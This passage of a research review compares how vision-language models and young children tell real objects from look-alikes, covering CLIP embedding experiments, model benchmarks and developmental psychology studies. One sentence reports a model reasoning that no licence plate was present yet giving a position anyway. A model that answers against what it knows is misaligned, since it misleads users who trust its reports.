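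On the actual pictures, the direction gave 88 per cent accuracy without any text. Shifting the best pair of descriptions raised its accuracy from 81 to 89 per cent. The largest gain, from 61 to 94 per cent, came from one of the worst pairs, in which the look-alike description was just "dog pareidolia". The best result, about 95 per cent, came from a single shifted description and a threshold, with α around 0.75, which put most of the weight on the direction rather than the words.

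The team also tried the direction on searches of Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, and paid online workers to judge the top five results. For "a photo of a real dog" and its equivalents in other categories, the shift raised the share of results showing the real thing from 66 to 83 per cent. For the bare name of the category, the figure rose from 23 to 78 per cent. Searches for look-alikes remained harder, perhaps because toys, drawings and accidental resemblances have little in common. Results for "an image of an object that looks like a dog" improved from 46 to 60 per cent.

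The team moved a picture's embedding along this direction toward "real" and looked up its nearest neighbour at each step. Look-alikes gave way to real members of the category, but larger shifts sometimes reached a different category. Moving a real object's embedding the other way can deliberately cause errors. After a large enough shift, a captioning system built on CLIP described a real spider as a "handmade sculpture of a spider".

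These results support the view that CLIP's picture embeddings contain the distinction between real objects and look-alikes, and that an ordinary description extracts only part of it. They also add to Marsili and colleagues' evidence that labels can help a model handle look-alikes it hasn't seen. The direction came entirely from labelled examples, and it worked for a category whose look-alikes were not among them. However, those look-alikes were toys, statues and drawings, like the ones in the other categories.

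### A real thing or an ordinary photograph?

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The team picked the pictures by hand and tested one small, early version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. They also tried several thresholds and step sizes and reported the best result. With 1,200 pictures and a single number to adjust, this probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, but it makes the comparison with the plain pairs of descriptions somewhat unfair, since those had no threshold to tune.

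It is less clear what the direction measures. Drawings differ from photographs in style, and even photographs of toys and statues often have plain backgrounds and studio lighting, so a direction that only separated ordinary snapshots from other images would do well on such a set. The effect of prompt wording gives some reason to suspect this. Against the same look-alike description, "A photo of a dog" scored 78 per cent and "An image of dog" only 65. Adding "real" to "A photo of a dog" raised its score by just three points, so the word "photo" may account for much of the effect one would expect from "real".

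Style is easy to read from CLIP's embeddings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, adapted a larger CLIP model to sort web pictures into natural images, renditions (mostly sketches, paintings and graphics) and ambiguous cases. At one setting, 98 per cent of the pictures it classified as natural were natural, but it found only about 40 per cent of the natural ones. Their labelling rule counted pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural, which would presumably include an ordinary photograph of a bronze horse. A style detector could therefore catch RoLA's drawings but miss many of its statues.

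Cohen and colleagues report their search results by category but don't separate toys, statues, drawings and accidental look-alikes, so their figures don't show how much of the success comes from drawings. A better test would use photographs of a toy car on a real road and a real car in a studio. If the direction tracks style, it should misclassify both.

### Drawings in the training data

CLIP recognises drawn objects far better than networks trained on ImageNet do, and some researchers took this as a sign that it had learned what objects look like in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspected that the reason was the many drawings in its training data. They used about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions, after near-duplicates were removed. At least 7.9 per cent of these were renditions, such as drawings, compared with at least 0.4 per cent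 of ImageNet's training pictures.

The team trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of about 57 million pictures, varying the number of renditions in each set. They also cleaned the test sets, because several collections that supposedly held only drawings or only photographs contained both.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
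| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. The proportional loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding more photographs alone is unlikely to close the gap. Training on photographs did help with renditions, since the remaining accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. But training on drawings improved accuracy on drawings much more efficiently than training on photographs did.

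Recognising renditions has the same drawback for look-alikes as training on line drawings, because the tests count "dog" as the right answer for a drawn dog. A model trained only on photographs would accept fewer drawings as dogs, but mainly because it failed to recognise them, and its training data would still include many photographed toys. A search engine needs a model that recognises a drawn dog and also identifies it as a drawing. Comparing the real/look-alike direction in models trained with and without renditions would show whether training on drawings helps with the second task as well as the first.

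### Faces on sockets and wood grain

Accidental look-alikes, such as an electrical socket that resembles a face, are harder to explain by style because the photographs are ordinary. Face detectors are a useful comparison because they don't depend on the wording of a question. Hamilton and colleagues found that a detector saw more illusory faces once its training included animal faces, and they conclude that detecting animal faces may partly explain why a complex visual system sees faces in objects. Human annotations fit this conclusion. Of the 4,522 illusory faces that Chen and colleagues analysed, people had read 1,114 as human-like and 1,035 as animal, so a detector designed only for human faces is unsuited to many of them. RetinaFace detected a face in 2.5 per cent of the human-like ones and 0.7 per cent of the rest.

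When the category was widened from human faces to all faces, more objects could be falsely accepted as members. Some vision-language models have a broad category of "face" and treat everything in it as human. LLaVA-1.5 called nearly half of the animal-like faces "human" when the instructions defined "human" as "a human face". Chen and colleagues suggest that the captions these models learn from mostly use "face" for a person's face.

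Models that learn from captions don't always do this. SmolVLM, another small chatbot-style model, labelled almost every real face "human", but only about 5 per cent of the illusory faces and almost none of the shuffled or blank controls. It labelled nearly 90 per cent of the illusory faces "other".

### Questions that assume the wrong object

Chatbots face another difficulty because users' questions often assume something about the picture. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 258 everyday photographs. For each one, a vision-language model called Qwen3.5-Plus named an object in the picture and a similar kind of object that was absent. One photograph shows a newspaper but no magazine. The tested models then answered four questions about each picture. Two asked directly whether each object was there. The other two assumed that an absent object was present. One asked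 about the similar object, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", and the other, as a control, asked about an unrelated object, such as a television. The right response to both was to point out that the object wasn't there.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The researchers ran five of the ten models both with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer.

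| Model | Is there a newspaper? | Is there a magazine? | Where is the television? | Where is the magazine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8 | 79.8 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, reasoning | 100.0 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 68.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 96.1 | 82.9 | 77.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 96.5 | 62.8 | 19.4 | 1.9 |
| Average of all 15 runs | 97.4 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 43.5 |

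The second column, the simplest measure of false acceptance, shows that models wrongly accepted the similar object about 22 per cent of the time. They missed an object that was really there less than 3 per cent of the time. Models did much worse when resemblance was combined with a false assumption than with either alone. In the five models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning lowered the average for the last question from 61 to 40 per cent. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on this question, the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the picture contained no licence plate but that it had to answer anyway, then gave the position of a nearby sign.

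Many of these failures are therefore not failures of vision. Some may not be failures at all, since someone who asks where the magazine is probably means the newspaper, and a helpful friend might just answer. Scores also depend on who grades such replies. Seed-2.0-Lite often corrected the user and then gave the position of the similar object, and its score on the last question fell from 68.6 to 54.3 per cent when a stricter model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the replies. Qwen3.5-Plus ranked first under both graders, but it had also chosen the pairs of objects, which may have favoured it. A human check of part of the data found that 113 of 114 objects labelled absent were absent, so mistaken labels can't explain much.

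### Knowledge that overrides the picture

A model can also make mistakes without any misleading words. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one detail of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. A shoe with four stripes is a look-alike that a counterfeiter might make. A five-legged puma is still a puma, but counting its legs also tests whether the model checks the details once it has recognised the whole.

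Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2 per cent of the time. Yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" removed the need to count, but across all the subjects the models answered them correctly for only 25 per cent of the altered pictures. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the picture barely helped. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so some of the pictures are hard for people too.

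Removing the background raised the models' average from 17 to 38 per cent. The models seem to use the background, such as the shoe around the stripes, to identify the familiar object and infer the usual answer.

Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of a vision-language model's image encoder, and it got the number of legs right 95 per cent of the time. As with CLIP's direction, the information reaches the embedding but not the answer. Such a test needs access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the five models don't release, so it presumably used other models. It doesn't prove that the same information was available inside Gemini or o3.

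### Models released in 2026

Cohen and colleagues tested whether CLIP could tell real things from toys, statues and drawings. No published study appears to have run the same test on a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests of related abilities, and the results are mixed.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, and it scored 60 per cent. The best model in the original study scored 20 per cent on the counting questions. The two scores may not cover exactly the same mix of questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models have improved.

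Lan and colleagues then built a harder test of the same kind. They generated pictures that contradict expectations, discarded those that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, and had people check the rest. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had average scores between 18 and 31 per cent. Because the pictures were chosen for being difficult, these scores are a poor guide to how often the models fail in general.

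The most relevant part of the test shows familiar objects made of the wrong material, such as a ceramic mug with a furry surface. Each case pairs an original picture with an altered one and asks two yes-or-no questions about the material in each. A model scores only if it answers all four correctly. The six models scored between 28 and 52 per cent. If errors on the four questions were independent, 52 per cent would mean about 85 per cent accuracy on each question. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the two models that reached 52 per cent, even though the test was supposed to include only cases it had got wrong. Presumably, some of its apparent failures were due to faults in the pictures or answers that human checkers later fixed.

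The strongest result for newer models is on a different kind of imitation, AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gave 19 models four labelled examples and asked them whether each portrait was real or made by AI. In June 2026, the best models did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties. In July, two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, beat that group's average, although the models' confidence still predicted their accuracy less well than people's confidence did. Skill at this task doesn't necessarily carry over to telling real objects from look-alikes, because an AI-generated portrait may contain small traces of the software that made it, while a photograph of a wooden dog is a real photograph without such traces.

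## Shape, names and function in children's categories

Vision-language models learn from pictures and captions. Children hear objects named too, but they also handle them and see what they do. Experiments can separate these sources of information by giving a child an object that looks like one thing but has the name, insides or function of another.

### Extending a new name by shape

In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a wooden object and called it a "dax". According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the children then saw other objects. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched in size and texture but had a different shape. The researcher either held up one object and asked "is this a dax?" or held up two and asked which was a dax.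 The children mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape.

Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. It is measured differently in networks, so when networks trained on infant-like vision classify an image of a cat with elephant skin as a cat, this doesn't show that they would extend a new word as a child does. In children, the bias matters for look-alikes because a child who names things by shape will give a toy, a statue or a paper cut-out the same name as the real thing.

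The bias usually appears by the second birthday and seems to grow with vocabulary. Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a study that followed eight children, with a median age of 17 months, from when they spoke fewer than 25 nouns. As they learned more nouns, they paid more attention to shape when extending a new noun to other objects. This correlation in eight children doesn't establish which change causes the other. A training experiment by Larissa Samuelson provides better evidence about causes. For seven weeks, 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects from categories organised by shape and heard the objects named. They then extended new names by shape more than untrained children did and learned more object names outside the laboratory.

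Learning object names may change which shapes children treat as the same. *Action Alters Shape Categories* (Smith, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which Smith reduced familiar things to three or four simple solids in the right arrangement. Two-year-olds who knew many object names for their age recognised these as easily as detailed models, while children of the same age who knew fewer names didn't recognise them at all.

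*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 papers, puts the average effect at 0.55 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, about 71 per cent of children would choose shape more often than chance. Results varied widely, and the analysis attributes about 95 per cent of the variation to real differences between studies rather than sampling error. It found no reliable change in the bias between the ages of about one and six and a half, although some individual studies report that the bias grows and others that it shrinks. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that journals favoured positive results, but differences in method could produce the same pattern.

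English speakers supplied 405 of the 486 effects in that analysis, so it provides little evidence about other languages. One proposal is that children learn the shape bias from manufactured objects such as hammers, which vary in colour and size but nearly all have the same shape. Consistent with this, Tsimane' speakers in Bolivia, who grow up with fewer manufactured objects, showed a weaker bias than English speakers. *The origins of the shape bias*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat part of that study, with mixed results. American adults matched objects by shape overall, but the result depended on which object they had to match.

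Researchers also disagree about what the shape bias is. It could be a habit of attention, formed because shape has been a reliable guide to most of the nouns a child knows, or children could be using shape as evidence of what kind of thing an object is. The bias is usually stronger when the experimenter names the object than when she only asks which things are alike, which suggests that it isn't a general preference for shape, though some experiments cast doubt on this difference. In some studies, two-year-olds extended names for manufactured things by shape alone but used both shape and texture for animals. If so, children should be less likely to call a cow-shaped mug a cow than to call a paper comb a comb.

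### A shared name against a likeness

A child can call two things by the same name without believing that they have anything else in common. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds hold that belief. They showed the children sets of three pictures, such as a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark. The experimenter called the shark a "fish", although it looked more like the dolphin than the tropical fish. She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water, then asked how the shark breathes.

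Adults had confirmed that name and appearance conflicted in the pictures. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, they rated the pairs meant to look alike at 5.49 on average, and the pairs with a shared name at 2.46. The table gives the share of answers that followed the name. In the second row, name and appearance supported the same answer because the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin".

| What the participants were asked | Answers following the name (%) |
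|---|---|
| Hidden properties, name against likeness | 68 |
| The same, with name and likeness in agreement | 88 |
| The same, repeated with clearer instructions | 73 |
| Hidden properties, with synonyms instead of one name | 63 |
| Which coloured dot to put on the picture | 57 |
| Properties that depend on looks, such as weight | 49 |
| Adults, hidden properties, name against likeness | 86 |

The third row repeats the test in the first row. Without any information about the other two pictures, four-year-olds picked the correct hidden property 53 per cent of the time, so they didn't already know the answers. In the first experiment, 37 per cent of the children consistently followed the name, and none consistently followed the likeness.

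The synonyms tested whether children were merely matching sounds. One rabbit was called a "rabbit" and the other a "bunny", and in some sets the child had to work out, for example, that a rose is a flower. The dots tested whether children would follow a shared name even when it was irrelevant. The difference between 63 and 57 per cent is uncomfortably small, and only the first figure is reliably above chance. Gelman and Markman point instead to individual children's answers. Only 6 per cent of those who heard synonyms went by appearance on more than half of the questions, compared with 25 per cent of those who placed dots.

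Children were less discriminating about which properties a shared name predicts. A large pearl and a small one, for example, differ in weight even though both are pearls. When asked about properties like weight, four of 20 children consistently went by looks, which was correct, four consistently went by the name, and the other 12 followed neither consistently.

These results show that four-year-olds can set aside a strong resemblance when an adult has told them what the thing is, but not that they could have worked it out themselves. In the second row of the table, an adult wrongly called a shark a "dolphin", and the children accepted the label and drew the wrong conclusion about its breathing. Gelman and Markman expect young children to rely much more on appearance when they have to form the category on their own.

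Even without a lesson, though, children of this age don't always expect things that look alike to have the same insides. Susan Carey showed children aged four to ten a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals together. The children knew that real monkeys breathe, eat and have babies, and all of them except one group of four-year-olds denied that the toy did any of these things. A monkey and a clockwork toy differ much more than a shark and a dolphin, which probably made the decision easier.

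### The skunk with a raccoon's heart

Frank Keil gave children an animal's properties and asked what it was, rather than giving them its name and asking about its properties. As Gelman and Markman describe the study, one animal looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and bones, had raccoon parents and gave birth to raccoon babies. The youngest children said it was a skunk. Children were willing to treat what was inside as important only from about second grade, at seven or eight.

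In a better-known version, which Keil published in 1989, doctors altered a raccoon by dyeing its fur, bleaching a stripe down its back and giving it a smelly sac. Children of about five generally said it had become a skunk, while children of nine or ten generally said it was still a raccoon. But the five-year-olds resisted changes that crossed a larger boundary, such as making a porcupine look like a cactus. This fits the results for the mechanical monkey, in that appearance misled them more when the two kinds were similar than when they were very different.

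Keil's results don't contradict the shark experiment, because the tasks differ. In the shark experiment, children are told that the animal is a fish and only have to decide whether its name or its appearance better predicts how it breathes. Keil's task, in which they hear about a raccoon's heart, requires them to know that hearts and parents matter more than stripes in deciding what an animal is. A four-year-old may believe that animals with the same name have the same kind of insides without knowing which facts determine the name. Preschoolers likewise accept the word "sponge" for a sponge that looks like a rock, once they know what it is.

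### Does the name count as one more likeness?

Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues accept that a shared name changes children's answers but reject the idea that children infer from it that the objects are of the same kind. Their model, SINC (Similarity, Induction, Naming and Categorization), treats the name as one more feature of the object, like its fins or its colour. Young children weight the name heavily, partly because sounds tend to draw their attention away from what they see.

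A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the shark differs from the dolphin in one visible feature and from the tropical fish in three. Suppose also that each visible difference halves the similarity and a difference in name divides it by ten.

similarity of shark and tropical fish = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

similarity of shark and dolphin = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

If children choose in proportion to similarity, they pick the tropical fish 0.125 ÷ 0.175, or 71 per cent, of the time. Without names, the shark's similarity to the dolphin rises to 0.5, and they pick the fish only 20 per cent of the time. The calculation doesn't include what kind of animal each one is, yet it gives roughly the result in the first row of the table.

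Synonyms are a problem for this account. "Bunny" and "rabbit" sound nothing alike, so they should count as different names, and the calculation would again give 20 per cent instead of the 63 per cent that four-year-olds reached. The model could still fit this result if children had learned to associate the two words, which they often hear together in "bunny rabbit". Another problem is that tones and emotional sounds don't help young children sort things as words do, which is surprising if a name works mainly by being heard.

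The two accounts make opposite predictions about children who know what kind of animal they are looking at but hear no names. Kloos, Fisher and Sloutsky (2005), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Induction Early in Development*, tested this with 16 children of about five. The drawings showed bug-like creatures of two kinds, pets called Ziblets and dangerous animals called Flurps. A Ziblet always had more fingers than buttons on its body, and a Flurp had fewer. Each creature also had one of two general looks, based on the size, shape and colour of its wings, tail and other parts, and these looks were unrelated to its kind.

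After a short lesson, the children sorted new creatures correctly 95 per cent of the time. The experimenter then pointed to one creature, said that it had a property such as thick blood, and asked which of two others had it too. One matched the first creature only in appearance, and the other only in kind. The children chose the creature of the same kind only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They still remembered the rule, because they afterwards sorted the same creatures correctly 82 per cent of the time. *When Looks Are Everything*, a fuller account of this line of work, also reports that children learned the categories and used them for sorting but ignored them when deciding which animals shared a property.

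In a published comment, Susan Gelman and Sandra Waxman objected that Ziblets and Flurps aren't real kinds. They compared sorting creatures by whether they have more fingers than buttons to sorting them into "evensies" and "oddsies", and argued that nobody would expect the members of such a group to share a type of blood. They added that Ziblets and Flurps might both be kinds of bug, so a fact about one could apply to the other.

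Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher (2007), in *What's beyond looks?*, replied that the children had been told much more than the ratio. They were told that the two kinds lived in different places and behaved differently, and that Ziblets had more fingers because a chemical in their blood made the fingers sticky for catching food. Biologists also use a ratio, of tail stripe to tail circumference, to tell two species of mouse apart. If the children had thought that the property applied to all bugs, they would have chosen at random rather than by appearance. More broadly, Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher object that the rival account does not specify what a child must know about a new animal before treating it as a kind, so its supporters can explain away any failure.

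The reply answers the objection that the rule was arbitrary, but the rule still took effort to apply. A child had to count fingers and buttons on three drawings to answer a question that didn't mention counting, while a match in appearance was visible at once. The children may have believed that kinds matter but not checked, in which case they would wrongly accept look-alikes just as they would if they didn't believe it. A child who can tell a look-alike from a member when asked may still treat it as a member when the question is about something else.

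Children don't always need a name to look past appearance. In one condition of Gelman and Markman (1987), *Young Children's Inductions from Natural Kinds*, three- and four-year-olds saw only the pictures but still often chose the animal of the same kind when small visible details showed what it was. Those details presumably included some that the children already associated with an animal, and the children could notice them without counting.

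The dispute then moved to whether names make things look more alike. Young children, unlike adults, say that two pictures are more similar when they share a name. Sloutsky and Anna Fisher count this as support for SINC. Noles and Gelman (2012), in *Disentangling Similarity Judgments from Pragmatic Judgments*, contest this reading. A child who hears two names just before the question "which looks more like this one?" may take the names as a hint about the answer the adult wants. Since the child's answer is the only evidence, it is hard to tell whether the names changed how similar the pictures looked or only how the child answered.

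Four-year-olds usually follow the name an adult gives an object. Without a name, they follow appearance unless a familiar and easily visible detail suggests otherwise. So a parent who calls a toy cow "cow" may lead the child to expect it to have a cow's other properties.

### Moving an object changes which shapes go with it

Children learn about objects by acting on them as well as by hearing their names. Smith tested whether a movement could change which shapes two-year-olds group together. She showed 120 children, aged 24 to 35 months, a rounded object 6 centimetres wide and high, and called it a "wug". Some children moved it back and forth along a strip of painted grass, and others moved it up and down a painted tree. Others only watched the experimenter make one of these movements, or saw the wug standing still.

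The children then saw objects that were stretched upwards or sideways, to 8, 12 or 16 centimetres. Half of the children chose which of two objects was a wug, and the other half said yes or no to each object. Children who had moved the wug sideways or up and down favoured objects stretched in the same direction. In the yes-or-no version, moving the wug widened the range of shapes they accepted in that direction, mostly for objects of intermediate length. Children who had only watched showed no such preference.

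A second experiment, with 120 other children, used an object with a larger bump at one end and a smaller one at the other. Some children held it by one end and pushed it forward and back, while others held both ends and rotated it. The rotating group extended the object's name more to symmetrical shapes, and the pushing group extended it more to lopsided ones. As in the first experiment, only watching the movements made no difference.

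These results are striking, but each combination of movement and question had only 12 children. In the choice version of the first experiment, the two moving groups differed by about three standard deviations, which is a very large difference for this kind of research. Smith also ran separate tests on the children who acted and the children who watched, and doesn't report a direct test of the difference between them. She acknowledges that children may simply have looked more closely at an object they were moving.

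Handling objects doesn't always have this effect. In a larger experiment with 336 children aged 17 to 30 months, one group explored the objects before every trial and the other did not. Exploring made no difference to how the children extended names or how well they remembered them, although children who spent more of their exploration on the object with the matching shape had a stronger shape bias. Unlike in Smith's experiment, nobody told the children how to move the objects, which suggests that a specific, repeated movement matters more than handling as such.

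The wug didn't work better when moved in one direction than the other, and the children received no reward for moving it. The experiment therefore shows that action had an effect even without feedback on the action. This effect could make look-alikes more convincing. Children push toy cars along the floor in the direction that real cars travel, so the movement would emphasise exactly the shape features that the toy copies.

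### What an object does

When children learn an object's function, they learn about an outcome as well as a movement. Infants use appearance to predict such outcomes. When 15-month-olds learned that an object made a sound if tapped, they expected the same of objects with the same shape rather than those with the same colour or material. A look-alike that stayed silent when tapped would contradict this expectation, and could in principle teach an infant to look for another cue.

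Several experiments suggest that infants can learn categories by seeing what objects do. Birgit Träuble and Sabina Pauen showed unfamiliar tool-like objects to infants about a year old. The infants sorted the objects by a particular part only if they had seen what that part did. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman found that seeing what objects did helped 14-month-olds to group them, but hearing a shared name did not. By 18 months, both helped, at least for the categories in the experiment.

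Deborah Kemler Nelson and her colleagues found that even two-year-olds would extend an object's new name to something that worked like it rather than to something that looked more like it overall. The children did this when they could see how the object's structure made it work. Functions that seemed arbitrary given the object's appearance had less influence.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) reports a study in which Landau's team asked children which of several objects was a comb. The children were more likely to choose a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than a toy rake or a plastic fork, although the rake and fork could comb hair. In an older experiment, Dedre Gentner showed children two unfamiliar machines, one with a face that changed when the child moved a lever and another that gave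 out jelly beans. The children then saw a machine that looked like the first but gave out jelly beans. Younger children mostly named it by its appearance, while older children were more likely to name it by its function.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions children are asked. "Comb" is a familiar word, and children have heard adults use such words for pictures and toys, so choosing the paper comb may show only that they know how people use the word, not that they expect paper to untangle hair. Children haven't heard a new name for a new tool used in this way, so function can influence their answers more.

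When function did outweigh overall shape, it usually depended on a visible part. In Träuble and Pauen's experiment, sorting by function and sorting by the important part produced the same groups, so the demonstration may only have drawn the infants' attention to that part. In terms of the two-cue classifier, it raised the weight on a cue that the overall outline had overshadowed. Kemler Nelson's results fit this explanation, since function helped most when children could see its connection with the object's structure.

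To show that function overrides appearance, an experimenter would need a copy whose important part looks right but doesn't work, such as a hammer with a head of painted foam. A child who had only learned to look at the head would accept the foam hammer on sight, while a child who had learned that hammers have to drive nails would want to try it and would then reject it. The experiments with infants didn't include such copies, so the more modest explanation, that function directs attention to the part that performs it, is enough to explain their results.

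Even this modest effect could help with look-alikes the child hasn't met before. Many toys and ornaments copy an object's outline but leave out its working part, and a child who has learned to check that part will reject them, whatever they are made of. But an adult might teach the same lesson by pointing to the part and naming it. In Booth and Waxman's experiment, 18-month-olds benefited from names and from functions, but the experiment didn't test whether either group would have been harder to fool with a new imitation.

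## Children's judgements about deceptive objects

A child who tries to drive a nail with a foam hammer soon finds out that it isn't a real hammer, though it still looks like one. Since the early 1980s, developmental psychologists have studied when children can keep both facts in mind. These studies use "deceptive objects", which are imitations that people at first mistake for the real thing.

### The sponge that looks like a rock

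Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, showed preschool children a sponge that looked like a rock, and the children found out what it was by handling it. The experimenter then asked what it looked like and what it really was. Most children between four and five gave the adult answers, "rock" and "sponge". The vast majority of three-year-olds said that it looked like a sponge and was one, as Moll and Tomasello (2011) report in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*. When the study was repeated with Chinese children, it found similar errors and similar changes with age, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

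A child who says that the object looks like a sponge makes a realism error, and a child who says that it really is a rock makes a phenomenism error. Only the phenomenism error is a false acceptance. A child who makes the realism error knows what the object is and is wrong only about how it looks, so the typical three-year-old in this study wasn't fooled by the sponge.

The error children make depends on the question. If an experimenter puts a glass of milk behind a red filter, three-year-olds insist that it looks like milk, not fruit punch. But when asked about its colour, they mostly say that the liquid really is red.

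In *Children's Perseverative Appearance–Reality Errors Are Related to Emerging Language Skills*, Deák, Ray and Brenneman (2003) counted both errors in 36 children, 12 of each age. Each child answered the two questions about six objects, such as an eraser that looked like a peanut. The table shows the percentage of objects for which children gave each pattern of answers. In the few remaining answers, children swapped the two words.

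| Age | Both answers right | "Peanut" twice (phenomenism) | "Eraser" twice (realism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 35 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| 5 | 68 | 2 | 28 |

The three- and four-year-olds did hardly better than guessing, which would get both answers right for 25 per cent of the objects. Unlike in most earlier studies, the three-year-olds made mostly phenomenism errors, but a group of 12 is too small to support a firm conclusion. Five-year-olds almost never said the eraser was really a peanut, though they still often said it looked like an eraser.

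Children's accuracy did not differ reliably between convincing and unconvincing imitations. Three of the objects were good fakes, which fooled some adults even as they handled them, and three were obvious ones, such as a pen shaped like a carrot. On average, children answered both questions correctly for 1.4 of the three good fakes and 1.2 of the three obvious ones. If children made errors because the objects fooled them, they should have made more errors with the good fakes.

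### Whether the questions cause the errors

The questions are odd because "What does it look like?" often just means "what is it?" Hansen and Markman found in 2005 that preschoolers did better when the conversation made clear that looks and reality might differ. The questions also come in pairs with the same two possible answers, so a child who gives the same answer to both will always get one wrong.

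Deák and colleagues tested this with photographs that involved no deception, such as a monkey holding cookies. They asked children whether the animal looked like a monkey or like cookies, and which of the two it had. Three-year-olds answered both questions correctly for only 28 per cent of the photographs, four-year-olds for 43 per cent and five-year-olds for 62 per cent. It's hard to believe that most three-year-olds were confused about whether the monkey had the cookies. Children who did badly on these questions also tended to do badly on the deceptive objects, with a correlation of 0.58 after allowing for age.

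Another explanation is that young children can't think of one object as belonging to two categories. Deák and Enright (2006), in *Choose and choose again*, gave 42 three- and four-year-olds several tasks to compare the explanations. In one, the experimenter encouraged children to give more than one name to things such as a dog puppet, which most three-year-olds can call both a dog and a puppet. Neither success at this task nor memory for a list of made-up words predicted success with deceptive objects. But children who made errors with deceptive objects also tended to make errors on simple pairs of questions about a tree and a flower, such as which one grows tall and which one smells good. Children who made these errors were also worse at noticing when a question had more than one possible answer. Deák and Enright suggest that such children treat a topic as settled once they have answered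 one question about it.

These results show that the standard task is a poor measure of whether a child understands deceptive objects, but they don't show that young children understand them fully. Flavell, Green and Flavell (1986), in *Development of Knowledge About the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, argued from seven studies that many three-year-olds have little or no grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, since they failed even the simplest tasks and didn't improve with teaching. Deák and colleagues reply that the teaching was brief and the studies were too small to detect a modest improvement. Tasks that let children answer without words are a better way to find out what they understand.

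### Answering with an object

In an early study, King (1971) tested children aged four to six with a short and a long stick, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads or tails at the ends of two lines change how long they look. *All great ape species* (Karg et al., 2014) reports that 58 per cent of the children succeeded on a version without words, while 30 per cent answered both spoken questions correctly.

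Sapp, Lee and Muir (2000) asked three-and-a-half-year-olds which of several objects someone could photograph to get a picture of a rock, or use to wipe a table. The children did very well, although they made the usual errors when they had to answer in words. Sapp and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds understand the difference between appearance and reality, and that the spoken task hides this understanding.

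Moll and Tomasello object that the children could have picked correctly without understanding the difference between how an object looks and what it is. In three of the four experiments, the objects looked quite unlike each other. The choices for the photograph included a cup and an apple, so any child who could see that the sponge resembled a rock would choose it. The fourth experiment offered both a real rock and the rock-like sponge, but the adult asked only for something to wipe off dirt, so a child just needed to know that the sponge wipes.

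This is a good objection to the claim that the children grasped the general distinction. But the fourth experiment is the most useful of the set for the narrower question of whether a look-alike fools a child. The two objects looked much the same, and a child who mistook the sponge for a rock would have had no reason to prefer it for wiping.

In their own experiments, Moll and Tomasello tested 24 children with an average age of about three years and two months on six pairs of objects, such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. The experimenter showed what each object did without naming it, and the child tried it too, for instance by rubbing out pencil lines. The experimenter then made the difference between real and apparent explicit in the request, asking for "the real, true chocolate" and for "what only looks like chocolate". Children picked the right object 69 per cent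 of the time when asked for the real thing and 62 per cent when asked for the imitation, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Another 24 children of the same age were given a matching task instead of a choice. The experimenter held up the chocolate-like eraser, with a chocolate bar and an ordinary eraser on the tray, and asked which of the two it looked like and which it really was. When asked what it looked like, the children correctly pointed to the chocolate bar 64 per cent of the time. When asked what it really was, they correctly pointed to the ordinary eraser only 34 per cent of the time, significantly less often than expected by chance.

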